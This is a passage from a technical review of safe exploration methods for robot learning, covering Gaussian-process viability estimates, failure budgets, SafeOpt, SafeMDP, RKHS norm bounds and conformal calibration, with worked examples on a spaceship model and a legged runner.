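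Learning the whole viable set may also be unnecessary. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, consider an engineer who already has a controller and wants to change its actions only where they are fatal. In each viable state, the estimated set then has to include the viable action closest to the controller's choice and exclude any unviable action at least as close. If the spaceship's controller always chose action 1, only state 3 would need a correction, and the value of action 0 in state 2 would not matter. In a test on the continuous spaceship, the learned set was 43% smaller than the true one, but the resulting actions differed from the best ones by only 2% of the action range on average.

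### The Gaussian process version

A table of values can't cover continuous states and actions, so Heim and colleagues model Λ_Q with a Gaussian process over state-action pairs. The usual formula for the safe probability, with a safety level λ as the threshold, gives the probability that a pair's Λ_Q is above λ.

The true measure can't be negative, but a normal distribution always gives some probability to negative values. Heim and colleagues interpret the probability below zero as the chance that the pair is unviable. With a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that chance is 16%.

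This approximation gives even a known failure a probability of about one half of being viable. Recording the failure as 0 pulls the mean at that pair to about 0, where the formula gives one half however small the standard deviation is. A failed pair is therefore excluded from the estimated viable set only if the required confidence is above one half. The probability is also close to one half far inside the unviable region, where all the recorded values are 0.

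To compute Λ̂(s), the learner measures the range of actions in s whose probability of being viable exceeds a required confidence. Heim and colleagues use a lower confidence here, which gives an optimistic set, and a higher one to get the cautious set from which the learner chooses actions.

Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this version because the spaces are no longer finite and the model's assumptions can reduce the estimated measure of a viable pair to zero before anyone has tried that pair. Learning can also be slow. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Grande, Walsh and How, 2014) showed that earlier methods using Gaussian processes to learn rewards without a model of the dynamics took exponentially many steps to find the best policy.

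### Outdated targets

A table replaces each old value with the new one, but a Gaussian process keeps both as separate measurements. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that old samples can contain incorrect estimates, which interfere with newer ones.

For the spaceship, the first trial of action 1 in state 3 recorded a 3, because state 4 still looked safe. Later trials of the same pair record the correct value, 0. Suppose the model assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and has almost no other information about this pair. After one 3 and one 0, its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.35, so the probability it gives that this fatal action is viable is close to 1. It takes 13 zeros in total to bring that probability below 0.95.

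Zeros from actual failures never become outdated, because the failures were observed directly. The other values depend on the current estimate of Λ, so they can become outdated when it changes. One possible remedy is to store the next state instead of its estimated measure and recompute all the values whenever the estimate changes. If the kernel settings are fixed, this changes the results y but not the kernel matrix, so the matrix doesn't have to be inverted again. However, the new values change the estimate of Λ, so the learner has to repeat the calculation until the estimate stops changing.

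*Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation* (Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to rewards in automated laboratory experiments with a fixed number of steps. The method uses a separate Gaussian process for each time step to predict the total remaining reward. After every experiment, it refits these models from the last step back to the first, so each one learns from up-to-date values. Across five simulated problems, it approached the best result in fewer experiments than the comparison methods.

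Recomputing doesn't remove every error. If the estimate is wrong in one region, all trials that end there share the mistake, and Bloor and colleagues explain that assuming more noise in each value doesn't average it away. They also note that if the model slightly misplaces a sharp step in the estimated values, the values on either side have errors in opposite directions. Such a step can occur at the edge of a viable set.

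*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also works from stored transitions but uses classifiers to identify the states from which the system can stay safe for a limited number of steps.

Another option is never to store estimates as data. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) describes a method from 2003 that models the reward at each step as the difference between two unknown values:

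reward = Q(current pair) − γ Q(next pair) + noise

Q is the total discounted reward still to come, and γ is the discount factor. The observed rewards are the data, and they don't change when the estimate of Q does. Because the relation is linear in Q, Bayes' rule gives an exact Gaussian process if the noise is Gaussian. The method can't be applied directly to the safety measure, which has no such linear relation because Λ(s′) depends on which actions have values above zero.

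## Exploring with an estimate that is still being learned

A physical robot cannot keep trying fatal actions until its estimate of the safety measure has converged. Heim and colleagues therefore let the learner choose each action from the unfinished estimate, although that estimate cannot yet guarantee safety.

### Two sets from one Gaussian process

The learner uses the estimate for two purposes that call for opposite errors. After each step it records the estimated measure of the next state, and an estimate that is too low can do lasting harm, because a viable pair recorded as 0 may never recover. When it chooses an action, an estimate that is too high is worse, because it can lead to a crash. Heim and colleagues get two sets from the same Gaussian process by requiring different confidences:

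```
optimistic set:  pairs (s, a) with P(Λ_Q > 0)      > γ_opt
cautious set:    pairs (s, a) with P(Λ_Q > λ_caut) > γ_caut
```

The user chooses the confidences γ_opt and γ_caut and the safety level λ_caut. If γ_caut is at least as high as γ_opt, the cautious set lies inside the optimistic one. Their Algorithm 1 then repeats these steps:

1. Compute both sets from the current Gaussian process.
2. Among the actions that the cautious set allows in the current state, take the one with the largest standard deviation. If it allows none, take the action with the highest P(Λ_Q > λ_caut).
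3. Run the system for one step.
4. If it failed, record 0 and restart in a random state from the cautious set. Otherwise, record the quantity of actions that the optimistic set contains in the new state, and continue from there.
5. Update the Gaussian process with the recorded value.

This search can only choose an action in the state that the system has reached, whereas the searches for a failure boundary described earlier could run their next trial anywhere in the range.

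Suppose a system with four possible actions has just arrived in a new state. The required confidences are 0.7 for the optimistic set and 0.85 for the cautious set, and the cautious level is 0.5.

| Action | Mean | Standard deviation | P(Λ_Q > 0) | P(Λ_Q > 0.5) | In optimistic set | In cautious set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.73 | yes | no |
| B | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.95 | yes | yes |
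| C | 1.2 | 0.2 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 | yes | yes |
| D | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.40 | no | no |

The optimistic set contains three actions here, so the learner records a 3 for the step that led to this state. It then takes action B, the more uncertain of the two actions in the cautious set. If only A and D were available, the cautious set would be empty and the learner would take A.

Action A is probably viable, but it may not leave enough room for error. If the cautious level were 0 instead of 0.5, A would pass the test because its probability of 0.89 is above 0.85, and the learner would choose it over B. A can also enter the cautious set without being tried. If trials of similar actions reduced its standard deviation to 0.4 and left its mean at 1.0, P(Λ_Q > 0.5) would rise to 0.89. The cautious set can grow this way as long as the kernel correctly specifies which actions are similar.

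In both simulations, Heim and colleagues raise the thresholds linearly during the run. Low thresholds at the start allow fast exploration, and higher ones later reduce failures and speed up convergence. Raising the thresholds also changes the recorded values. If γ_opt rises from 0.7 to 0.9, action A drops out of the optimistic set, and the next visit to this state records a 2 instead of a 3. The old 3 stays in the data, which adds to the problem of outdated targets.

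### The two simulations

The first test used the continuous spaceship. Heim and colleagues deliberately gave the Gaussian process a bad starting mean, so that most of the initial optimistic set lay outside the true viable set. The initial cautious set also included a large region of fatal actions. After 250 steps, the estimated measure and the optimistic set were both close to the truth, and 20 of the steps (8%) had ended in a crash. The learner had traced these crashes back to the earlier mistakes.

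The second test used the spring-legged runner. The starting estimate was conservative, with its mean set around a known running motion. Heim and colleagues recommend starting from a motion that is stable or at least drifts away slowly, because the learner can then reduce its uncertainty nearby before going further. After 500 strides, the learner had found most of the viable set while staying cautious, and 40 of the strides (8%) had failed.

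Most of the difficulty came from the runner's non-smooth edge, where physically impossible combinations of state and angle begin. The measure shrinks gradually towards the other edges, so the learner could estimate where they were with few or no failures. The simulation counts an attempt at an impossible combination as a failure, so some of the runner's 40 failures probably have no equivalent on a real robot.

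### How much the cautious set helped

The paper's text gives no failure rate for a learner that explores without the cautious set, so the 8% failure rates do not show how many failures the set prevented. For the spaceship, such a rate would depend heavily on the starting states. Under the same equations of motion, a ship that always uses half thrust and restarts at s = 0.3 after every crash will crash in its fifth second, so 20% of its steps fail. With the same thrust, a ship that starts at s = 0.1 never crashes. If every step starts from a new random position with a random thrust, about 34% of the steps end in a crash, mainly because many steps start too close to the ground. A fair comparison would need a learner that uses the same restarts as Algorithm 1 and differs only in how it chooses actions.

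The tests were also easy in several ways. Both systems have one state variable and one action, so the Gaussian process had only two inputs. Heim and colleagues could compute the true viable sets by brute force, which they say made it easy to choose reasonable kernel settings. For the runner, they took the kernel from a deliberately wrong model, which is more realistic but still requires a simulation. They also chose the threshold schedules by hand. The paper gives a single failure rate for each system, with no spread over repeated runs.

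Restarting after a fall is also difficult on hardware. The algorithm continues from a random state in the cautious set, which for the runner means a particular height and forward speed in mid-air. A real robot would have to reach that state from standing, possibly through states the learner has not yet explored. A running robot takes 500 strides in only a few minutes, so the number of steps matters much less than the 40 falls.

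### Protecting a single controller

Algorithm 1 explores wherever it is most uncertain, but an engineer who only wants to protect an existing controller doesn't need the whole viable set. The constrained controller of Massiani and colleagues takes the action in an estimated safe set K that is closest to the original controller's choice.

In each viable state, K must include the viable action closest to the original choice and exclude any unviable action that is at least as close. Massiani and colleagues call the state-action pairs that must be excluded the critical set.

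If the five-state spaceship's controller always chooses action 1, the critical set consists of actions 0 and 1 in state 3. Of the 12 state-action pairs, K must exclude these two and include three, one for each viable state. Each of the other seven can be in K or not, so 2⁷ = 128 sets produce the same behaviour in the viable states. Some of these sets include every action in the doomed state 4.

The general theorem applies to any closed set K that contains the best viable action for every viable state. The constrained controller makes the right choice in every viable state if and only if K contains no critical pair. The proof is short:

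- Suppose K contains no critical pair. The best viable action is in K, so the controller picks an action at least as close to the original choice. If that action were unviable, it would be critical and K could not contain it. The action is therefore viable, and no viable action is closer.
- Suppose K contains a critical pair. In that state, a fatal action is at least as close to the original choice as the best viable one. The controller will then choose a fatal action, or at best face a tie between a fatal action and a viable one.

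This result also suggests a simple way to explore by running the constrained controller and learning from what happens. As long as K contains critical pairs, the controller keeps choosing them in the states it visits, and the learner gets the data it needs to exclude them. The learner doesn't have to search for fatal actions that the controller would never take.

Massiani and colleagues tested this on the continuous spaceship, with a controller whose thrust was a linear function of position. They used the Gaussian process learner from Algorithm 1, again with a conservative initial estimate, but replaced the search for uncertain actions with the constrained controller. They ran 20 episodes of at most ten steps each and updated the learner's kernel settings after every ten episodes. The ship crashed four times in 196 steps, the last time in episode 15.

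In this run, the learned set was 43% too small, but the thrusts were only 2% off on average. The largest difference was 10% of the thrust range. When the original controller instead chose its actions at random, almost any part of the boundary could matter, and the learned set was only 9% too small after 197 steps.

Four crashes in 196 steps is a rate of 2%, compared with 8% for Algorithm 1 on its version of the spaceship. But Algorithm 1 started from a deliberately bad estimate, while this test started from a conservative one and allowed a maximum thrust of 0.8 instead of 0.5. In the equations of Heim and colleagues, the higher thrust would move the point of no return from s = 0.565 to s = 1.16, so far more states would be viable.

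The theorem describes a set that is good enough, but not how many failures it takes to learn one. A fatal action may have to cause a crash, possibly several steps later, before the learner excludes it. The result also holds for only one controller at a time. If the five-state spaceship always used full thrust, its critical set would be empty, because full thrust is viable in all three viable states. A learner that watched only that controller would learn nothing about action 1 in state 3. If the engineer then switched to a controller that always chooses action 1, the old estimate might not prevent it from failing. Massiani and colleagues raise this problem for methods that keep improving a controller while they learn, since the critical set changes with the controller.

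### Crashing in a model instead

Heim and colleagues expected that larger systems would require a model of the dynamics. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* uses such a model, with neural networks instead of a Gaussian process. An ensemble of networks learns from an initial set of recorded data to predict the next state. The method then trains a safety filter entirely in simulated runs of this model, where crashes do no damage. Like the constrained controller of Massiani and colleagues, the filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that it classifies as safe.

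A learned model can be badly wrong far from its data. The method therefore penalizes the filter for entering regions where the networks disagree, just as it does for a crash. The filtered controller then collects new data on the real system. These data extend the region where the model is reliable, so the next filter can allow more actions. The cautious set in Algorithm 1 grows in a similar way, but its learner can't test risky actions in a model first.

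The tests compared the method with three others, one with no safety mechanism, on a cart balancing a pole and on a simulated walker. The walker has 17 state variables and six actions, far more than the spaceship or the runner. Averaged over ten runs, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the others, and it never had more than one failure in a run on the cart. These comparisons provide a baseline, which the 2019 simulations lacked.

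However, the counts exclude initial data collection, so an engineer without recorded data may face additional failures at the start. On the walker, performance was good early but then stopped improving, which suggests that the reliable region is hard to extend when there are many state variables.

### A fixed budget of failures

None of these methods lets an engineer specify in advance how many failures are acceptable, and neither does a penalty for failure. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the best controller safe, but their proof applies to the finished controller, not to the trials before it. They also warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration.

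*Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for finding the best setting of a system in a fixed number of trials, of which only a fixed number may fail. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review that covers 110 hardware studies, places this problem between the more common problems of constrained optimization, in which only the final setting has to be safe, and safe optimization, in which every trial has to be safe.

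The method models the objective and each constraint with a separate Gaussian process and adjusts a required safe probability ρ after every trial. It works with z = Φ⁻¹(ρ), the number of standard deviations that corresponds to ρ:

new z = z + (2.33 − z) F / b − (2.33 + z) b / (2n)

F is 1 if the last trial failed and 0 if not, b is the number of failures left, and n is the number of trials left. The values 2.33 and −2.33 correspond to safe probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The first correction raises ρ after a failure, and raises it more when few failures are left. The second gradually lowers ρ, and lowers it faster when the remaining budget is large.

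Suppose ρ is 0.5 and 60 trials remain:

| Last trial | Failures left | New required safe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 6 | 0.45 |
| Failure | 5 | 0.64 |
| Failure | 1 | 0.99 |

In the last case, the rule saves the one remaining failure for late in the search. If all the following trials succeed, ρ falls back to 0.5 only when about 15 trials are left.

When ρ is above 0.5, the method considers only settings whose probability of being safe is at least ρ. When ρ is 0.5 or less, it can try any setting, but it multiplies each setting's score by that probability. This lets it reach a separate safe region while still avoiding settings that are known to fail. It also searches this way until it finds a first safe setting, so it doesn't need one to start from. Once the budget is used up, ρ stays at 0.99.

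The score comes from the theory of level crossings. It multiplies the probability density of f(x) at a level u, an estimate of the best achievable value, by the expected steepness of f at x. If u were the failure threshold instead, the same formula would measure how likely the failure boundary is to pass near x, but Marco and colleagues use it only to find an optimum.

They compared the method with two established methods for constrained optimization, both of which had to stop when their budget ran out. The table shows the average number of safe trials out of a planned 100.

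| Test function | Failures allowed | Constrained expected improvement | Constrained entropy search | Budget rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six parameters | 10 | 68 | 61 | 90 |
| Ten parameters | 10 | 15 | 16 | 28 |
| Three parameters, correct kernel settings | 15 | 21 | 14 | 52 |

The budget rule had the most safe trials on all three functions and got closest to the optimum on average. But it sometimes used up its failure budget before completing all the trials. Completing 100 trials with at most ten failures requires at least 90 safe trials. The average run reached 90 with six parameters but only 28 with ten. With three parameters, it needed 85 safe trials and had 52, even though the kernel settings were correct. The initial ρ of 0.1 on the first two functions may be part of the reason, since it encourages risky trials at the start.

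The number of failures can also exceed the budget. If 50 trials remain after the last allowed failure and each has exactly a 0.99 probability of being safe, the chance of at least one more failure is about 40%, assuming the trials are independent and the model is right. An engineer who cannot accept an extra failure would have to stop testing as soon as the budget is used up.

In a more practical test, Marco and colleagues tuned four controller gains for a simulated cart with a pole, where a trial failed if the cart went past the end of its rail. With 100 trials and 15 allowed failures, the budget rule found a better controller than the other two methods. They ran no hardware tests, but Stenger and colleagues mention later work that applied failure budgets to a robot.

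A budget of failures limits how closely the search can follow the failure boundary. If the probabilities are right, a budget of ten failures lasts 20 trials on average when each trial has a 0.5 probability of being safe. At a probability of 0.9 it lasts about 100 trials, but each trial is further from the estimated boundary or in a better-known region. The rule for ρ does not depend on what the search is looking for, so an engineer could use it to set γ_caut in Algorithm 1 instead of a hand-made schedule. Neither paper tests this combination.

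### When failures are acceptable

In *Viability in State-Action Space*, Heim (2019) argues that engineers should design robots to survive occasional failures, because guaranteeing safety would require a perfect model. The robot has to be sturdy enough for a few falls, and a fall must not cause unacceptable damage to people or surroundings. A quick and easy reset also helps. Engineers can run some of the risky trials in a controlled area, and a controller with soft gains can make a robot stumble and fall more slowly.

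Heim and colleagues consider Algorithm 1 suitable where failures are "costly but not critical", and give robots with soft parts and small to mid-sized legged robots as examples. Marco and colleagues describe an industrial drill, where a few bad settings may break drill bits but the search can lead to faster drilling. Their counterexample is autonomous driving, where a single failure can kill someone. Failures are also critical for a full-scale humanoid if, as Meng and colleagues warn, one uncontrolled fall can damage it beyond repair.

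Researchers disagree about how informative failures are. Heim describes them as typically uninformative, while Marco and colleagues call them a valuable source of knowledge. The answer depends partly on what the learner is trying to find. A fall gives little indication of how to make a robot run faster, because most falls score equally badly. But a fall does help locate a failure boundary, because it shows which side of the boundary a setting is on. It is also the only direct observation of the safety measure that Algorithm 1 gets.

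Marco and colleagues give another reason to accept some failures. A method that allows none has to start in a known safe region and expand it carefully, so it will miss a better safe region elsewhere. But Heim and colleagues cite a result by Moldovan and Abbeel that cautious exploration can often converge sooner than riskier exploration in systems where some mistakes cannot be undone. For example, a rover stuck in a crater can learn nothing more about the terrain outside it.

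## Exploration with safety guarantees, and what they assume

If a single failure is unacceptable, every trial has to be safe, including the early ones used to estimate the boundary. Several algorithms have a proof that, with high probability, all their trials will be safe. Each proof depends on something the engineer must know before the first trial.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the template for many later algorithms. SafeOpt starts from at least one setting the engineer knows is safe. The Gaussian process gives every setting a lower confidence bound, μ(x) − βσ(x), where β is a multiplier. In the simplest version, SafeOpt certifies a setting as safe when this bound is above the threshold, and runs trials only at certified settings. Each result narrows the error bars nearby, so trials at the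 edge of the certified set can expand the set.

In the two-trial example, with +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2, a setting is safe if f is above 0. With a multiplier of 3, the lower bound at x = 0.25 is 0.87 − 3 × 0.23 = 0.18, so SafeOpt certifies that setting. At x = 0.5 the bound is 0.65 − 3 × 0.42 = −0.62, so SafeOpt does not run a trial there, even though the probability that the setting is safe is 0.94.

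To the right of the first trial, the certified set ends at x = 0.30. Suppose the next trial takes place there and returns the predicted value, 0.83. The set then extends to x = 0.70. If a trial at 0.70 also returns its predicted value, the set extends to 0.94, just short of the estimated boundary at x = 1. (SafeOpt would never have run the failed trial at x = 2, but it can use the result if someone else did.)

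The original version certifies settings with a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance. A new setting x′ is safe if some certified setting x satisfies

μ(x) − βσ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ t

Sui and colleagues point out that the lower bound alone also works in practice, which removes the need to know L.

SafeOpt is designed to find the best safe setting, so it considers two kinds of trial. An expander is a certified setting where a result at the top of its confidence interval would certify at least one new setting. A maximizer is a certified setting that could still be the best. SafeOpt tries the expander or maximizer with the widest interval. An engineer who only wants to map the boundary would drop the maximizers.

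By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and SafeOpt eventually comes within ε of the best setting it can reach. For 100 reachable settings, noise of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's formula gives more than a billion trials for this guarantee. Like any method that allows no failures, SafeOpt also misses safe regions separate from the one it starts in. It needs a safe setting to start from, and even one can be hard to find, as it was for the nine-parameter controller on ATRIAS.

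Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on random functions, film ratings, and recordings of rats' muscle responses to spinal stimulation. SafeOpt very rarely chose an unsafe option, while an ordinary Bayesian optimizer soon did. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied the algorithm to flying robots, starting from a controller known to be safe.

### The worst-case bound

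The proof needs a multiplier β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every setting x and after every trial

In this guarantee, f is one fixed function and the probability concerns only the noise in the readings, whereas a safe probability treats f as a random draw from the Gaussian process.

With B as an upper bound on a norm of f, explained below, Sui and colleagues use

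β² = 2B² + 300 γₙ ln³(n/δ)

where γₙ is the most information that n trials could provide about f. Even if γₙ were only 1, ten trials with δ = 0.01 would give a multiplier of at least 314. In the two-trial example, that would certify only settings within about 0.003 of the successful trial.

Newer proofs give much smaller values. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a bound that depends on where the trials took place:

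β = B + (R/σ_n) √(ln det(I + K/σ_n²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. In the two-trial example, R = σ_n = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 give β = B + 4.3.

An engineer can learn about the noise by repeating a safe trial, but B is much harder to find. It limits the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of the functions that can be built from the kernel. If f is a sum of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), its norm is given by

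‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

With ℓ = σ_f = 1, a single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. The norm grows quickly with steepness. A function that drops from +1 to −1 has a norm of at least 1.5 if the drop occurs over a distance of 2, at least 4.1 over a distance of 0.5, and at least 20 over a distance of 0.1. A function with a jump is not in the space, so no value of B is large enough.

Failure boundaries are where such steep drops are likely. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a factor *a* at every step. The system settles when *a* = 0.9999 and diverges exponentially when *a* = 1.0001, so a tiny change in *a* makes a large difference to the result.

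Without noise, the bound takes a simpler form, which Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use to check their norm estimates:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) √(B² − yᵀK⁻¹y)

In the two-trial example yᵀK⁻¹y is 2.31, so each value of B translates directly into a multiplier and a certified set.

| Assumed bound B | Multiplier | Certified set ends at |
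|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | x = 0.55 |
| 3.36 | 3.00 | x = 0.30 |
| 5 | 4.76 | x = 0.20 |
| 10 | 9.88 | x = 0.10 |

Using a multiplier of 3 therefore means assuming that the norm of f is at most 3.36. The two results give no reason to prefer that bound to one of 5 or 10.

The earlier example with a jump shows what happens when the claim is false. If f is +1 up to x = 0.3 and −1 beyond it, the trial at x = 0.3 returns +1. The certified set then grows past x = 0.7, but almost all the settings it adds are failures, and the next trial at its edge fails.

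### Other rules for choosing safe trials

Schreiter and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use a classifier to separate safe from unsafe regions. The classifier combines pass or fail labels with graded readings that are available only near the boundary. Unlike labels alone, these readings can warn of a failure before it happens. The method tries the most uncertain setting in the region classified as safe. Schreiter and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of failure, and they tested the method on holding up an inverted pendulum.

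In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) consider pairs of settings, one inside the certified set and one outside. They choose the pair for which a trial at the inner setting gives the most information about whether the outer one is safe. This trial can reveal more about the boundary than a trial at the most uncertain safe setting. In the two-trial example, a trial at x = 0.30 would reduce the standard deviation at x = 1 from 0.59 to 0.26, so a safe trial can give information about settings far outside the certified set.

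This rule needs no Lipschitz constant and works on a continuous range, whereas SafeOpt needs a finite list of settings. It also accounts for noise that varies between settings, because a noisier trial provides less information. Bottero and colleagues still need the norm bound B to prove that their method avoids unsafe trials with high probability and learns the value of the best reachable setting to any desired precision.

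### Getting back again

On a system that moves from state to state, a safe state may have no safe way out. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend SafeOpt to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. Before visiting a state, the algorithm checks three conditions:

- The lower confidence bound certifies the state as safe.
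- The system can reach it from the current safe set.
- From there, the system can return to the current safe set through certified states.

The last condition is stricter than viability. In the five-state spaceship example, state 3 is viable, but SafeMDP would not enter it from a safe set of states 1 and 2, because the ship could never climb back.

Turchetta and colleagues assume that the effect of every action is known and only the safety of the states is uncertain. They tested their algorithm on a terrain model of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre cells. The simulated rover failed if it tried to climb a slope steeper than 30 degrees, so the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees to leave a margin. The area included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

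SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe action. A version that always chose the most uncertain safe move was also safe but covered only a small part of the area. Turchetta and colleagues compare this version to the method of Schreiter and colleagues. The rover soon got stuck without the return condition, and it attempted an unsafe move when the safety condition was removed.

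In these runs, Turchetta and colleagues set β² to 2, which makes the multiplier about 1.4, instead of using the multiplier from the theorem. In the two-trial example, x = 0.5 would be certified with this multiplier but is rejected with a multiplier of 3. They also had to tune the kernel settings to get both safety and useful exploration. The success on Mars terrain is therefore evidence for the tuned algorithm rather than for the more cautious one that the theorem covers.

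### Guessing the multiplier

Such shortcuts are common. Fiedler and colleagues list published work with constants of 2, 3 and 4, and they knew of no earlier implementation that used a proven bound. To test whether the shortcuts matter, they generated 100 functions of one parameter, each with a norm of 10, and ran every version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function. Each run had 20 trials, and δ was 0.01 in the versions that used the proven bound.

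| Rule for the safe set | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Same, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proven bound, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proven bound, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proven bound, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
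| Lipschitz constant only | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Final performance is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the best possible value.

With the multiplier fixed at 2, the average failure rate looks tolerable for a sturdy robot, but on one function more than a quarter of the runs included an unsafe trial. The average in the second row is more misleading because, at 0.86%, it is below the permitted 1% even though the assumed norm was only a quarter of the true one. The theorem guarantees 99% safety for each function separately, and an engineer with a single robot can't tell whether its safety function resembles the worst one.

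With B set to the correct norm, no trial was unsafe, but almost a third of the runs never started exploring. Doubling B for extra safety raised that share to two-thirds. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that choosing a very conservative B doesn't solve the problem, partly because nobody knows what counts as conservative for a quantity with so little connection to everyday engineering knowledge.

### Limiting the slope instead

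The last row of the table is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It certifies a setting x′ directly from a reading y at x:

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ t

E is a limit on the size of the noise. If L and E are correct, every trial is certain to be safe. The Gaussian process still guides the choice of trials but doesn't determine which settings are safe, so a wrong kernel or multiplier can slow the search but can't cause a failure.

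In the two-trial example, suppose the engineer knows that f never changes by more than 2 per unit. Without noise, the reading of +1 at x = 0 certifies everything up to x = 0.5. If a trial there returns the predicted 0.65, the certified set extends to x = 0.82.

Engineers are more likely to know a limit on a function's slope than on its norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving the slope limit, L, from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Estimating L from trials on the machine would be circular, because those trials already have to be safe. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%, so the zero in the table is the result when the engineer's limit is correct. If the function has a jump, L is infinite, as is the norm. LoSBO also has no proof that it explores everything it safely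 could, although it explored well in these tests.

With several parameters, the certified set is a union of balls around the tried settings, each with radius (y − E − t)/L. The radius shrinks to zero as the search nears the boundary. With five parameters, halving the radius reduces a ball's volume to 1/32, so mapping the boundary closely takes very many trials.

### Estimating the norm from data

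Another response is to keep the norm bound and estimate B. The trials alone give only a lower limit on B. In the two-trial example, every function through both results has a norm of at least √2.31 ≈ 1.52, but the norm could be any larger number, depending on the function's values between the trials.

Tokmak and colleagues fill the gaps with random functions. After each trial, their algorithm does the following:

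1. Generate 1,000 functions that agree with the results so far, up to noise, and have random bumps elsewhere.
2. Compute the norm of each function and sort the norms.
3. Discard a number of the largest, and take the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network's estimate acts as a minimum, for extra caution.

The number of norms discarded depends on the required confidence. With the paper's settings, the algorithm can discard nearly 80 of the 1,000 norms, and there is still 99% confidence that the next function from the same source has a norm below B with probability at least 0.9.

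In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimated norm was too low for two functions. On a real inverted pendulum, the algorithm improved two controller gains over 30 rounds without an unsafe trial. The version used on the pendulum also estimated separate norms for small regions around the trials. A local norm can be much lower than the global one, since the steepest parts of f tend to lie in unsafe regions that the search never enters.

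The proof assumes that the norm of the real safety function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this puts them "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. The engineer no longer has to guess B but must accept a method for generating random functions, including how many bumps they have and how high the bumps can be. The norm estimate may be too low with probability 0.1, and the noise may exceed its bound with probability 0.01, so the guaranteed probability that all trials are safe is only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

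Wenzel and colleagues need no such distribution. They use the fact that the norm of the smoothest function through the data rises towards the true norm as the data become denser. For certain kernels, recent theory shows that how fast it rises depends on how smooth the true function is. They fit a curve to the rise and extrapolate it to infinitely dense data. A second procedure is meant to give an upper bound on the norm.

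On one-dimensional functions with known norms, the upper estimates were within 0.6% of the true values. One was slightly too low (4.49873 against 4.49880), so even this procedure doesn't guarantee an upper bound. It took up to 513 noise-free readings in one dimension and 6,561 in two, spread over the whole range, including any unsafe parts. Wenzel and colleagues therefore intend it for functions that a computer can evaluate freely, such as a slow control program that engineers want to replace with a fast approximation. For a robot, it could estimate the norm of a simulated safety function, but the engineer would still have to judge how far the real norm might exceed the simulated one.

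### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration takes the multiplier from held-out trials and needs neither a norm nor a correct kernel. It scores each of m held-out trials by how many predicted standard deviations the reading fell below the predicted mean, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the multiplier. If the next trial comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its reading falls below the resulting lower bound with probability at most α. This method accounts for the small number of held-out trials, whereas rescaling the variance to match the measured coverage does not.

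The position can't exceed m, so α can't be smaller than 1/(m + 1). To limit the risk to 5% for one further trial, the engineer needs at least 19 held-out trials. To keep the total risk over 30 further trials at or below 5% by adding up the individual risks, the engineer would need at least 599.

Safe exploration also violates the condition that the trials come from the same source. The held-out trials were run at settings that were already safe to try, while the next trial is at the edge of the certified set, where the model has less data and the function may be steeper. Even when the condition holds, the risk is an average over settings and may be much higher at some of them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes conformal guarantees as typically post hoc. Such guarantees are better suited to checking a finished estimate on fresh trials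 than to choosing the next risky trial.

### Other kinds of noise

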